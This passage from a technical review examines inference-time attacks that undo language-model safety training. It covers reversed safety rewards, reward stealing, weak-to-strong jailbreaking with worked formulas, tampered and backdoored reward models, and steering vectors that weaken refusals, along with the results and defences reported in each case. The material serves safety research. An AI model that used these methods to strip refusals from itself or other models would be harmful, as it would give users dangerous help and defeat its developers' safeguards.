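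Over most of the range, safer models became more harmful when reversed. Reversal was also more effective than direct training, although it required no training itself. But this pattern did not hold for models with the strongest safety training. When reversed, they tended to give short answers with little harmful content, and direct training was far more effective. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token shortcut caused this, since sustained harmfulness may require changes across a whole answer. The safety scores also came from a model trained on the same data as the models it judged, so an independent measure might show a weaker pattern.

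West and Aydin (2024) argue more broadly in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that training a model to separate good from bad more sharply also isolates that distinction from everything else, which makes it easier to invert without disturbing the rest of the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, an attacker who needs no access to the model's internals asks a well-aligned model to rewrite slanted texts neutrally, then trains a second model on the same pairs in reverse, so that it turns neutral answers into slanted ones. They sketch this attack but don't test it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites their argument as one of several difficulties for alignment.

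But the paradox is a poor reason to weaken safety training. In the two-answer example, raising the aligned model's refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts compliance from 10% to 1% for normal users and raises it from 98% to 99.8% for an attacker who reverses the safety signal. The base model already complied 70% of the time, which accounts for most of the attacker's advantage.

### Starting from the safety-trained model

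So far the attacker has started from the base model, but some developers publish only the safety-trained version. Its safety is in the weights, so the attacker has no outside signal to remove but can still add a reversed reward while the model generates text.

In the example, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. One unit of reversed reward multiplies these by 1/3 and 7, giving 0.3 and 0.7. These are the base model's probabilities, so the safety training has been cancelled. A second unit gives 0.1 and 4.9, or 0.02 and 0.98 after dividing by their sum, so the model now complies more often than the base model. An attacker who controls how the model chooses its tokens and has a suitable reward can therefore also reverse alignment that was trained into the weights.

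This idealized calculation assumes that the attacker's reward exactly matches the log-ratio for this pair of models, including its scale. Even the developer's original reward model might not match because, as Hamidieh and colleagues note, real training may fall short of the optimum that the formula describes. The calculation also treats an answer as a single choice between two options, which leaves out the errors of working token by token, and it assumes that the text remains coherent. Finally, compliance must already have some probability. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, but if the probability is tiny, the multiplier must be very large to make compliance likely.

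The attack's success also depends on how the attacker applies the reward. Suppose they reverse best-of-N by generating eight answers and keeping the one with the lowest safety score. A base model that refuses three times in ten would almost always produce at least one compliant answer (1 − 0.3⁸, or about 0.9999). The probability falls to 0.57 for an aligned model that refuses nine times in ten, and to 0.08 for one that refuses 99 times in a hundred. Searching through a model's own answers is much less effective for the attacker than reweighting them, for the same reason that best-of-N is poor at making an unsafe model refuse.

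### The Reward Stealing Attack

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, show that an attacker without the target's base model can infer a usable reward from a safety-trained model's answers. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains observed behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had already proposed using this technique to infer language models' hidden rewards and check their safety.

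The inferred reward R then steers a target model with the sign reversed:

p_attack(y) ∝ p_aligned(y) · exp(−α · R(y))

Qian and colleagues inferred R from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used it against that model and five others from three families. They also ran Emulated Disalignment, using a pair of small models to steer each target. The table gives their results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An answer counts as a success if it contains no standard refusal phrase. A GPT model rated severity from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

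| Target model | Reward Stealing: success | Reward Stealing: severity | Emulated Disalignment: success | Emulated Disalignment: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 3.22 | 81.5% | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 2.63 | 83.0% | 2.05 |
| Gemma 7B | 81.5% | 1.65 | 65.5% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.5% | 1.34 | 25.0% | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.5% | 2.13 | 40.5% | 1.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.5% | 1.53 | 36.0% | 1.20 |

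The severity scores suggest that the success rates overstate how harmful the Gemma models' answers were. Gemma 7B was counted as succeeding on four requests in five, but its average severity was only 1.65. For Gemma 2 27B, even if every refusal received the minimum score of 1, the remaining answers averaged no more than about 1.9. Many of these answers must have avoided the stock refusal phrases while giving little or no harmful help, as in the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The Llama results are more worrying because both the success rates and the severity scores are fairly high.

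The reward clearly works on models other than its source, but the table doesn't show how well it transfers. The low rate for Gemma 2 27B could mean that a reward inferred from Llama transfers poorly to Gemma, or that this model is harder to attack by any method. An older attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request succeeded on 69.0% of HarmBench requests with Llama 3.1 70B and on 9.0% with Gemma 2 27B, so much of the difference seems to come from the target models.

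Qian and colleagues also inferred rewards from models trained in other ways. A reward from a model trained by direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, worked about as well as the original. A reward from a model trained with automatically checkable rewards was weaker against Llama 3.1 8B but slightly stronger against Qwen 2.5 14B, as measured by a separate toxicity score.

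Zhou and colleagues left open whether customers of a hosted service could reverse a model's safety using only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Qian and colleagues tried this on two older OpenAI models. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 59.5% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15.5% with GPT-4o. They report an average severity of 2.39 for GPT-4o, which may cover only the successful attacks. If refusals score 1, the average over all answers could be at most 1.62. On open models, where the attacker controls the whole process, the attack still worked against two simple filters unless the filters were set very strictly.

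## What happens when guidance comes from an unsafe or tampered model?

An attacker who has no safety signal to reverse can supply a different signal, such as one from a small model trained to comply with harmful requests or a reward model that scores harmful answers highly. Guidance from small unsafe models has made several large open-weight models answer nearly every harmful request, although results on newer models vary widely. There is less evidence about tampered reward models, because most studies used them in training rather than during generation.

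### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Zhao and colleagues posted their attack in 2024 and published it in 2025. It works like the guide models of Liu and colleagues, but the large model is already safe and the small trained model is unsafe. For each possible next token,

p(token) ∝ p_strong(token) · (p_unsafe(token) / p_safe(token))^α

where p_strong comes from the large model, p_unsafe and p_safe come from the two small ones, and α sets the strength.

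Suppose the strong model refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. The unsafe guide refuses with probability 0.05 and complies with probability 0.95, while the safe guide refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. With α = 1, refusal gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.053, and compliance gets 0.05 × 0.95/0.1, or 0.475. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.10 for refusal and 0.90 for compliance. The guides have multiplied the strong model's odds of complying by 171, from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 1. With α = 2, they multiply the original odds by 171 squared, to more than 1,500 to 1.

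The simplest unsafe guide is a small base model. With this guide, the ratio is the reversed safety reward from the last section, calculated with small models. A base model that complies with probability 0.7 would raise the strong model's compliance to only about 0.53. Fine-tuning the guide on harmful answers makes the ratio larger.

### Results on five models

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter guides and used them against five larger models. The requests came from AdvBench, which has 520 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct, which has 100. An answer counted as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase. The table gives success rates without and with the attack.

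| Target model | AdvBench: without | AdvBench: with | MaliciousInstruct: without | MaliciousInstruct: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% | 89.0% | 100.0% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 82.0% | 100.0% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

By this count, only the two Llama models had much safety to lose, because the other three already answered most of the requests. But the Llama result is robust. The rate stayed at 96.5% or higher when the developer's standing safety instructions remained in the prompt, and a guide with only 1.3 billion parameters still reached 74.0% against the 70-billion-parameter model.

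With untuned base models as guides, the rate on the Llama models was only 35% to 40%. This may be an undercount. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a sample of answers from 1 to 5, and the average for the 13-billion-parameter model was 3.44. If the 39.8% of answers counted as successful had all scored 5 and the rest 1, the average would have been 2.6. Either the ratings cover only the successful answers, or the list of refusal phrases missed many harmful answers.

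The list can also miss refusals, which inflates the success rate. Llama 2-Chat 13B "succeeded" on 38.0% of requests in French without any attack, but a reward model rated those answers no more harmful than its English ones, which were nearly all refusals. Many were probably French refusals that the list did not recognize.

The unsafe 7-billion-parameter guide answered 96.5% of AdvBench by itself, but an attacker can get more harmful answers by using it to steer a larger model. GPT-4 gave the guide's answers an average harmfulness score of 3.47, compared with 4.07 for the attacked 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' answers shared little exact wording but scored 0.79 on a measure of similarity in meaning, so the large model seems to write its own version of much the same answer. None of these measures tests whether the harmful advice would work.

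### Why the first words matter so much

A small model can redirect one ten times its size because safe and unsafe models differ mostly at the start of an answer. Once an answer has begun harmfully, the safe model tends to continue it. Zhao and colleagues had an unsafe version of Llama 2 write answers to harmful questions, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of Llama 2-Chat at each position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over 500 samples, was highest for the first tokens and then fell. The two models shared about half of their ten most likely tokens at the start and more than 60% later.

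This also explains why the large model determines most of the wording. If the unsafe guide assigns a probability of 0.8 to a word in the middle of an answer and the safe guide assigns it 0.75, their ratio is only 1.07, and the large model's prediction hardly changes.

The measurements cover only Llama 2, but the similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B described in the last section suggests that the pattern is not limited to one generation. A harmful opening alone is not always enough, however. In earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, forcing Llama 2 to begin by agreeing succeeded only 33% of the time. When Qian and colleagues forced the opening on newer models, it succeeded only 53.0% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 21.5% with Qwen 2.5 14B, because the models often went back to refusing partway through. A guide that stays active can steer them back toward complying when this happens.

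Some models also become less safe when the operator changes how the software picks tokens. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) warns that such seemingly minor changes can greatly alter a model's vulnerability. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, changing only the sampling randomness produced an attack success rate of 80.3% on AdvBench with Llama 2-Chat 70B at the most effective setting. But GPT-4 rated the answers only 1.75 on average, which suggests that most of them did little harm.

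### Does the attack work on newer models?

Qian and colleagues ran weak-to-strong jailbreaking as a comparison for their own attack. The two measures are the same as those in the previous section's table.

| Target model | AdvBench: success | AdvBench: severity | HarmBench: success | HarmBench: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1% | 2.41 | 83.5% | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 1.95 | 88.5% | 2.27 |
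| Gemma 7B | 68.8% | 1.38 | 81.0% | 1.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.9% | 1.34 | 52.0% | 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18.8% | 1.08 | 43.0% | 1.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.7% | 1.07 | 8.5% | 1.13 |

The attack clearly carries over to Llama 3.1. It mostly failed against Gemma 2 27B, and it did no better than a forced opening against Qwen 2.5 14B on AdvBench. It reached 45.0% on HarmBench, with a severity of 1.45, against Qwen3 14B, a newer model trained to reason before answering.

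Some of the answers counted as successes were not usable text. The successful answers from Llama 3.1 8B had an average perplexity of 838, compared with 19 for Qian and colleagues' own attack. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, and gibberish scores high. In one published example, the attacked model produced a useless mixture of fragments in several languages that contained no refusal phrase.

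These figures may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Qian and colleagues chose the strength for each target by weighing success against fluency, and they had little reason to perfect a rival method. The drop from 99% on Llama 2 to 83% on Llama 3.1 70B is therefore weak evidence that newer safety training resists the attack better. The much lower rates for Gemma 2 27B are stronger evidence of resistance, because every attack they tried did poorly on that model.

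### Training the large model to resist

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence. They trained Llama 2-Chat 13B for 100 steps on 200 harmful requests with harmful answers, reversing the usual direction of training so that those answers became less likely. The training barely affected the model's other abilities. For example, when the prompt included one worked example, the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 32.2% to 31.5%.

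The defence gave modest protection. The paper's introduction reports a 20% reduction in attack success, but the detailed results show a drop of only 5 to 10 percentage points for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Attacks that only change the sampling settings showed a larger drop, of 20 to 40 points.

The formula suggests why. If the defence cuts the strong model's probability of complying from 0.05 to 0.01, the guides in the earlier example still multiply the odds of compliance by 171, which raises the probability to about 0.63. The attacker can then raise α to offset the defence's remaining effect. Anyone who already has the undefended weights can keep using them.

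### Changing the score in best-of-N

A tampered reward model can change the result without altering the language model or the answers it writes. Suppose best-of-N draws these four answers to a harmful request:

| Answer | Safety score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an explanation | 2 | 0 |
| Vague reply | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile rant | −3 | 0 |
| Detailed harmful answer | −2 | 3 |

The intended reward model selects the refusal. Reversing the sign of its score selects the rant, which has the lowest safety score but would not help someone who wants instructions. Substituting the attacker's score selects the detailed answer.

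In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by one common measure if the language model and the reward model meet minimum quality standards. With a malicious reward model, that guarantee no longer holds. An operator who monitors only the average reward would see nothing wrong, because selection keeps raising that average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the accidental version of this problem, which Lin and Zhang saw on their exam questions.

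In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn best-of-N into an attack by selecting responses with an unsafe reward, which can be as simple as the safety reward with its sign reversed. They derive an upper limit on how far this attack falls short of an ideal attacker. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1), but it is larger when the ideal attacker chooses responses that the sampling model rarely produces. The same weakness limits best-of-N when it is used for safety.

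Their experiments select among prompts rather than answers. A small language model writes many possible additions to a harmful request, and the attacker looks for one that gets the target model to comply. In the earlier version of the paper, *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the attack had a hundred tries per request and succeeded on 97.1% of requests with Vicuna 7B but only 3.9% with Llama 2 7B. These results show that search guided by an attacker's score can be effective against a weakly protected model, but the experiments did not test replacing the reward model in a working best-of-N system.

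### Direct tests of a harmful reward

The clearest test of a negative safety weight comes from a method for balancing several goals. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model on preferences for better answers and another on preferences for safer ones. They combined the two at each token:

p(token) ∝ p_helpful(token)^w₁ · p_safe(token)^w₂

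The weights must add up to 1, but either can be negative. Weights of 2 and −1 give the last section's reversal formula at α = 1, with the helpful model in place of the base model.

With no weight on safety, the answers had an average harmlessness score of −8.26. A weight of −1 lowered this to −11.96, and a weight of −4 lowered it to −14.88. Helpfulness rose slightly, from 7.28 to 7.49. As with Emulated Disalignment, the attacker doesn't need to train an unsafe model. Combining the two models' parameters instead of their predictions, in the same proportions, failed, and the published example is one word repeated over and over.

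The scores came from reward models and have no natural unit, so they don't measure how many harmful requests the system would answer. Qian and colleagues report those counts for their Reward Stealing Attack. They also show that an attacker needs little compute to make a reward model. They added a small layer to an existing 1-billion-parameter model and trained it in about 14 minutes on one graphics card.

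Limiting the strength of the signal limits the damage. If every token's reward must lie between −1 and 1 and β is 1, a malicious reward can multiply the odds between two tokens by at most e², or about 7.4. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), capping each token's reward improved ARGS at high signal strengths, as judged by GPT-4 in comparisons. That experiment tested unintentional errors in the reward model. Against a malicious model, a cap would help only if the attacker could not change it, and small changes in the odds could still add up over a long answer. The cap would also limit a genuine safety signal.

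### Reward models with hidden triggers

Users would soon notice a reward model that always prefers harmful answers, so a supplier tampering with one could instead add a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Shi, Liu and colleagues built a backdoored reward model for film reviews in *BadGPT* (2023). It was right 92.5% of the time on ordinary text, compared with 92.7% for a clean model, and the trigger worked in 97.2% of cases.

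In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Without the word, accuracy stayed normal even with 10% of the data poisoned.

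The trigger can be a phrase that ordinary users often type, rather than a secret word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used questions that begin with "How". They aimed to make a model write longer, more expensive answers, not harmful ones.

All three studies, and the later *GREAT* (2025), used the reward model to train a language model. Rando and Tramèr found it surprisingly hard to pass the backdoor on to the language model this way. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, ten times as much as it took to corrupt the reward model. One reason is that the language model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, and the attacker cannot label them.

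A guided decoder applies the reward model directly to the answers, with no training step in between. If best-of-2 sampling drew one safe and one harmful answer, Rando and Tramèr's backdoored reward model would pick the safe one about 75% of the time without the trigger and 44% with it. These figures are inferred from the reward model's measured accuracy, because no published test of a backdoored reward model in a guided decoder was found. They suggest that a backdoor is easier to plant in inference-time alignment than in weight-level alignment. It should also be easier to remove, because the operator can replace the reward model without retraining anything.

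The operator would first have to detect the tampering. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a simple check, in which the operator scores the same pair of answers with and without a trigger to see whether the preference reverses. The check is quick, but the operator must already have a trigger to test.

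## How can a steering vector weaken a model's refusals?

A steering vector weakens refusals when it moves the model's internal state away from the region that leads to a refusal. An attacker can choose a vector that does this, but a developer can also weaken refusals by accident. Refusals have failed under vectors meant to produce JSON or Portuguese text, and even under random vectors.

### How two averages make a vector

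The usual recipe is the subtraction of averages that produced InferAligner's safety vector. It works for any two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as answers with and without bullet points:

v = average state with the trait − average state without it

Suppose each state has two numbers, the first governing refusal and the second formatting. Two texts with bullet points produce the states (2, 6) and (1, 8), which average to (1.5, 7). Two texts without bullet points produce (4, 5) and (2, 5), which average to (3, 5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (−1.5, 2). The 2 is the formatting change the researcher wanted. The −1.5 appears because the texts with bullet points happened to have lower refusal values, and subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the sets.

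Careful pairing makes such accidents less likely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive activation addition, a common version of the recipe. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the letter of the answer, where the researchers record the model's state. This removes differences in topic and length, but the trait itself may still be connected to refusal inside the model.

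Like InferAligner's vector, the refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless requests, so subtracting it is a form of inversion. Li and colleagues compute candidate directions at several layers and keep the one that best controls refusal on a separate set of requests.

### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

A hypothetical model refuses whenever the first number in its state is above 2, so it refuses in the state (3, 4). Its refusal direction r is (1, 0). Subtracting 2r gives (1, 4), and the model complies. Adding the formatting vector (−1.5, 2) to the original state gives (1.5, 6), and the model also complies, although the person who applied the vector only wanted bullet points. A malicious supplier can deliberately build in this side effect, as in the attack that Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe.

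Projecting out a direction deletes however much of it the state contains:

new state = state − (state · r) r

Here r has length one, and the dot product state · r multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A request that the model refuses more firmly, with the state (5, 4), shows how this differs from subtraction. Subtracting 2 leaves a refusal value of 3, so the model still refuses, but projecting out always leaves 0. (Abliteration can make the same change permanent.)

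A developer can also project the refusal direction out of the steering vector, without editing the state directly. The formatting vector then becomes (0, 2) and moves the state to (3, 6). The model uses bullet points and still refuses.

Researchers measure the overlap between two vectors by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formatting vector has length 2.5, so its similarity to the refusal direction is −1.5/2.5, or −0.6.

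*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this threshold. If refusal depends on a score w · h for the state h, adding αv to h changes the score by α(w · v). Refusal ends when the score drops by more than the model's safety margin, the distance between its score and the threshold. A shrinking margin would also explain why steering makes jailbreaks more effective. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the score from 3 to 2.4, and a weak vector lowers it by another 0.5. Either change alone leaves the score above the threshold of 2, but together they lower it to 1.9.

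### From the Trojan Activation Attack to a single refusal direction

Wang and Shu's *Trojan Activation Attack* (posted in 2023, published in 2024) was an early deliberate attack. They assume an attacker who can run open-weight models but lacks the resources to fine-tune them. The attacker adds a vector to a model and offers it through a web service or a model-sharing site. Unsuspecting users then get misaligned answers to ordinary prompts.

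Wang and Shu make the vector by averaging the differences between the internal states of a safety-trained target model, such as Llama 2-Chat, and an unaligned "teacher", such as the Llama 2 base model. Emulated Disalignment also exploits what safety training changed, but it uses the output probabilities instead of the internal states. The published formula subtracts the teacher's states from the target's, so pushing the target towards the teacher requires a negative strength. The attacker chooses the middle layer where the two models differ most, then searches for a strength that changes the behaviour without making the text incoherent.

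Wang and Shu tested the attack on truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness in two instruction-tuned models, and judged it highly effective. They also plotted the internal states of Llama 2-Chat 7B for refusals and compliant answers. The two were mixed at layer 7 but formed separate clusters at layer 10.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that, in 13 open-weight chat models, projecting one direction out of the model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. An attacker could therefore weaken refusals with one vector per model.

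Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that several directions jointly control safety behaviour, with one of them dominant, according to *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). Also in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues used optimization to find multiple independent refusal directions.

These results are compatible with the 2024 finding, because removing one direction can stop refusals even if other directions also matter. Suppose the state has a third number, and the model refuses when the first and third add up to more than 4. In the state (3, 4, 2), they total 5, so the model refuses. Projecting out the first number lowers the total to 2, which ends refusal even though the third number also matters. Adding the vector (0, 2, −1.5) ends refusal too, by lowering the total to 3.5 without changing the first number.

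### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, applied each of 1,000 random steering vectors to 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. On average, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. An automated judge scored the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe. When people checked 100 of the Llama answers that it had marked as harmful, they agreed with it on 94.

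The vectors were large, each three quarters as long as the average state at that layer for Llama and half as long for Qwen. The formatting vector in the toy example is also half as long as the state (3, 4).

The abstract gives a range of 1–13%, down from 2–27% in the paper's first version, from 2025. Weaker steering probably explains much of the difference, because in the revision Korznikov and colleagues chose strengths that hardly affected general ability. Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge test, for example, fell by less than 1%. They also report that 353 of 1,000 vectors from another experiment each overcame refusals on at least five requests, but a caption still gives 668, apparently left over from the first version. Stronger steering can weaken refusals further. On one request about bombs, Llama's average compliance reached 18% when the vectors were twice as long as the state.

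Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for requests about economic harm to 13% for requests about fraud, so the 13% at the upper end of the new range seems to describe its most vulnerable category. The averages of about 4% are a better guide to a random vector's typical effect.

The other experiment used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's state into many patterns, few of them active at once. These features are popular for steering because people can often label them. Of 1,000 features, 817 made Llama 3.1 8B comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and the most harmful one made it comply with 35. Some of the most harmful features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

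Korznikov and colleagues consider such features at least as dangerous as random directions. On the bomb request, compliance was one to four percentage points higher with features than with random directions, but the average over all 100 requests was again 4.6%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the features acted at a later layer, where random steering does less damage.

Applying the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's hosted service at its default settings also led the model to write a scam email, after a note that it was not really going to write one. Goodfire had removed features associated with harmful content, but that can't catch features with harmless labels. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests wouldn't be reliable either, since a feature that made the model comply with requests in one category usually didn't do so in others.

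### Vectors that developers might want

Many developers would like a model that refuses less often or sticks to a format, though few would add a random vector. Xiong and colleagues made a vector for each purpose from harmless data. To reduce refusals, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. To make the model stick to a format, they used 400 instructions that asked for JSON, a structured data format. They then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests.

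With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B answered 38.5% of harmful requests, up from 2%. The benefit was tiny, as refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. The damage is unsurprising because this vector contrasts helpfulness with refusal, which makes it close to a reversed refusal direction. The result for the JSON vector is more informative because that vector has no obvious connection with safety. It raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2-Chat 7B answered from 0% to 11.5%, while valid JSON output rose from 61% to 74% on a separate test.

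An outsider who has no access to the vector can exploit the smaller safety margin. An automated jailbreak that rewrites requests succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 model, 95% with the compliance vector, and 88.75% with the JSON vector. Two other jailbreaks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but that test had only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, represents two answers. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports similar losses of safety from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

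Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of an answer. A small vector can therefore have a large effect for the same reason that a small guide model can.

Li and colleagues studied steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points for plain harmful requests but often exceeded 30 when the request came with a simple jailbreak template, which is consistent with the idea of a shrinking margin.

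A trait's meaning was a poor guide to its effect on attacks. The sycophancy vector generally made attacks easier, which seems natural because a sycophantic model tends to go along with users. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights made attacks harder. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, so part of the apparent gain in safety came from a general increase in refusals.

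*SteeringSafety* (2026) tested five steering methods for side effects beyond refusal, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Steering a model to stop refusing often worsened its judgments of commonsense morality, by up to 26%. Steering that targeted hallucination (producing false statements) moved one model's political views 21% to the right and another's 19% to the left. Testing only whether a steered model still refuses would miss these changes.

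### Emergent misalignment from steering

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector could have a similar effect without changing the weights. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, ran 6,000 coding requests through the original and the copy, and averaged the differences between their states. They then added three times this average to the original model's states.

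On two sets of harmful requests, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers. The vector raised the rate of such answers to 23.3% on one set and 35.3% on the other, compared with 19.8% and 28.7% for the fine-tuned copy. Steering also did more damage than fine-tuning in the five other models tested. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so a vector's effect depends on what the model learned in training as well as the size of the change it makes.

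Steering probably had a larger effect than fine-tuning because Cao and colleagues tripled the vector. At a strength of 1, which roughly reproduces the average shift from fine-tuning, the harmful rate was only 0.3%. It peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. The effect also depends on other settings, since a strength of 3 gave a harmful rate of 12.8% in this series but 23.3% in the main test.

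The evidence doesn't fully support calling this emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that in Betley and colleagues' work, a misaligned model could still refuse direct harmful requests but behaved badly when answering open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results mainly show that the vector weakens refusal across many subjects. A developer is also unlikely to make such a vector by accident, since it requires a model trained on bad examples.

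### Does overlap with the refusal direction cause the damage?

In the toy model, the formatting vector is harmful because it partly opposes the refusal direction. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on their trait vectors. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how attack success changed as they varied the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so attacks became easier with vectors that opposed the refusal direction and harder with vectors aligned with it. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such correlation.

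These correlations rest on few data points. The statistics for the smallest model imply about nine vectors per model. The vectors also fell into two groups, one that opposed the refusal direction and one that aligned with it. Any other difference between the groups could produce a similar correlation.

Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vectors tests the role of overlap more directly, because it changes only the overlap. This restores refusal completely in the toy model, but in the real models it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. Overlap therefore predicts the damage much better than it explains it. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: the vectors may affect other refusal directions, and later layers may recreate the component that the projection removed.

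In an August 2026 follow-up, Li and Kasneci, two of the same researchers, tested three trait vectors per model on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They compared two corrections, one that projected out the refusal direction and one that projected out a direction they had trained to preserve refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended trait and to refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success rates.

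| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction projected out | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction projected out | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Projecting out the refusal direction undid about 45% of the increase in Qwen 14B, but only 13% in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama. The learned direction did far better, and Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector can largely be separated from the useful part.

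In the Qwen results, both models became safer with the correction than they were without steering, which suggests that the correction did more than delete the harmful part of the vector. Deletion alone should only return safety to the unsteered level. A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Projecting the direction (0.96, −0.28), which is close to the refusal direction, out of the formatting vector (−1.5, 2) leaves (0.42, 1.44). The refusal component, which is the first coordinate, changes from −1.5 to 0.42, so the corrected vector makes refusal more likely than no steering does. The learned direction may work in the same way, turning the original vector into a mild safety vector. That would still be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't identify what caused the original loss of safety.

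If a vector weakens refusal only by opposing one direction, reversing the vector should strengthen refusal. The Qwen models mostly behaved this way, but in Llama 3.1 8B both the original and reversed vectors could do harm. At a strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak by an average of 29.9 percentage points, and the reversed vectors raised it by 23.6.

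Korznikov and colleagues reject the explanation that their autoencoder features weaken refusals simply by overlapping with the refusal direction. The 30 most harmful features had an average similarity of only 0.027 to that direction. Of the seven they list individually, four had positive similarities and three had negative. They suggest that steering disrupts the computations that produce a refusal, which would fit their finding that random vectors weakened refusals most in early and middle layers.

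Another of their experiments also points to some shared direction. They averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request, then rescaled the average to length one. Across the models they tested, the new vector produced about four times as much compliance on other requests as random vectors did, although the ratio was lower on Qwen 2.5 32B. In Falcon3 7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%.

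Random vectors with thousands of numbers are nearly at right angles to one another, so averaging 20 of them mostly cancels the parts they don't share. Rescaling the average then makes any shared component about 4.5 (√20) times larger. The successful vectors probably shared a small component that was too weak to make the model comply with most requests until averaging amplified it. That component may be a refusal direction that the usual harmful-minus-harmless subtraction misses. Korznikov and colleagues measured similarity to the refusal direction for the autoencoder features but not for these averaged vectors, so their results don't rule this out.

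## Can a shared steering vector hide a harmful effect?

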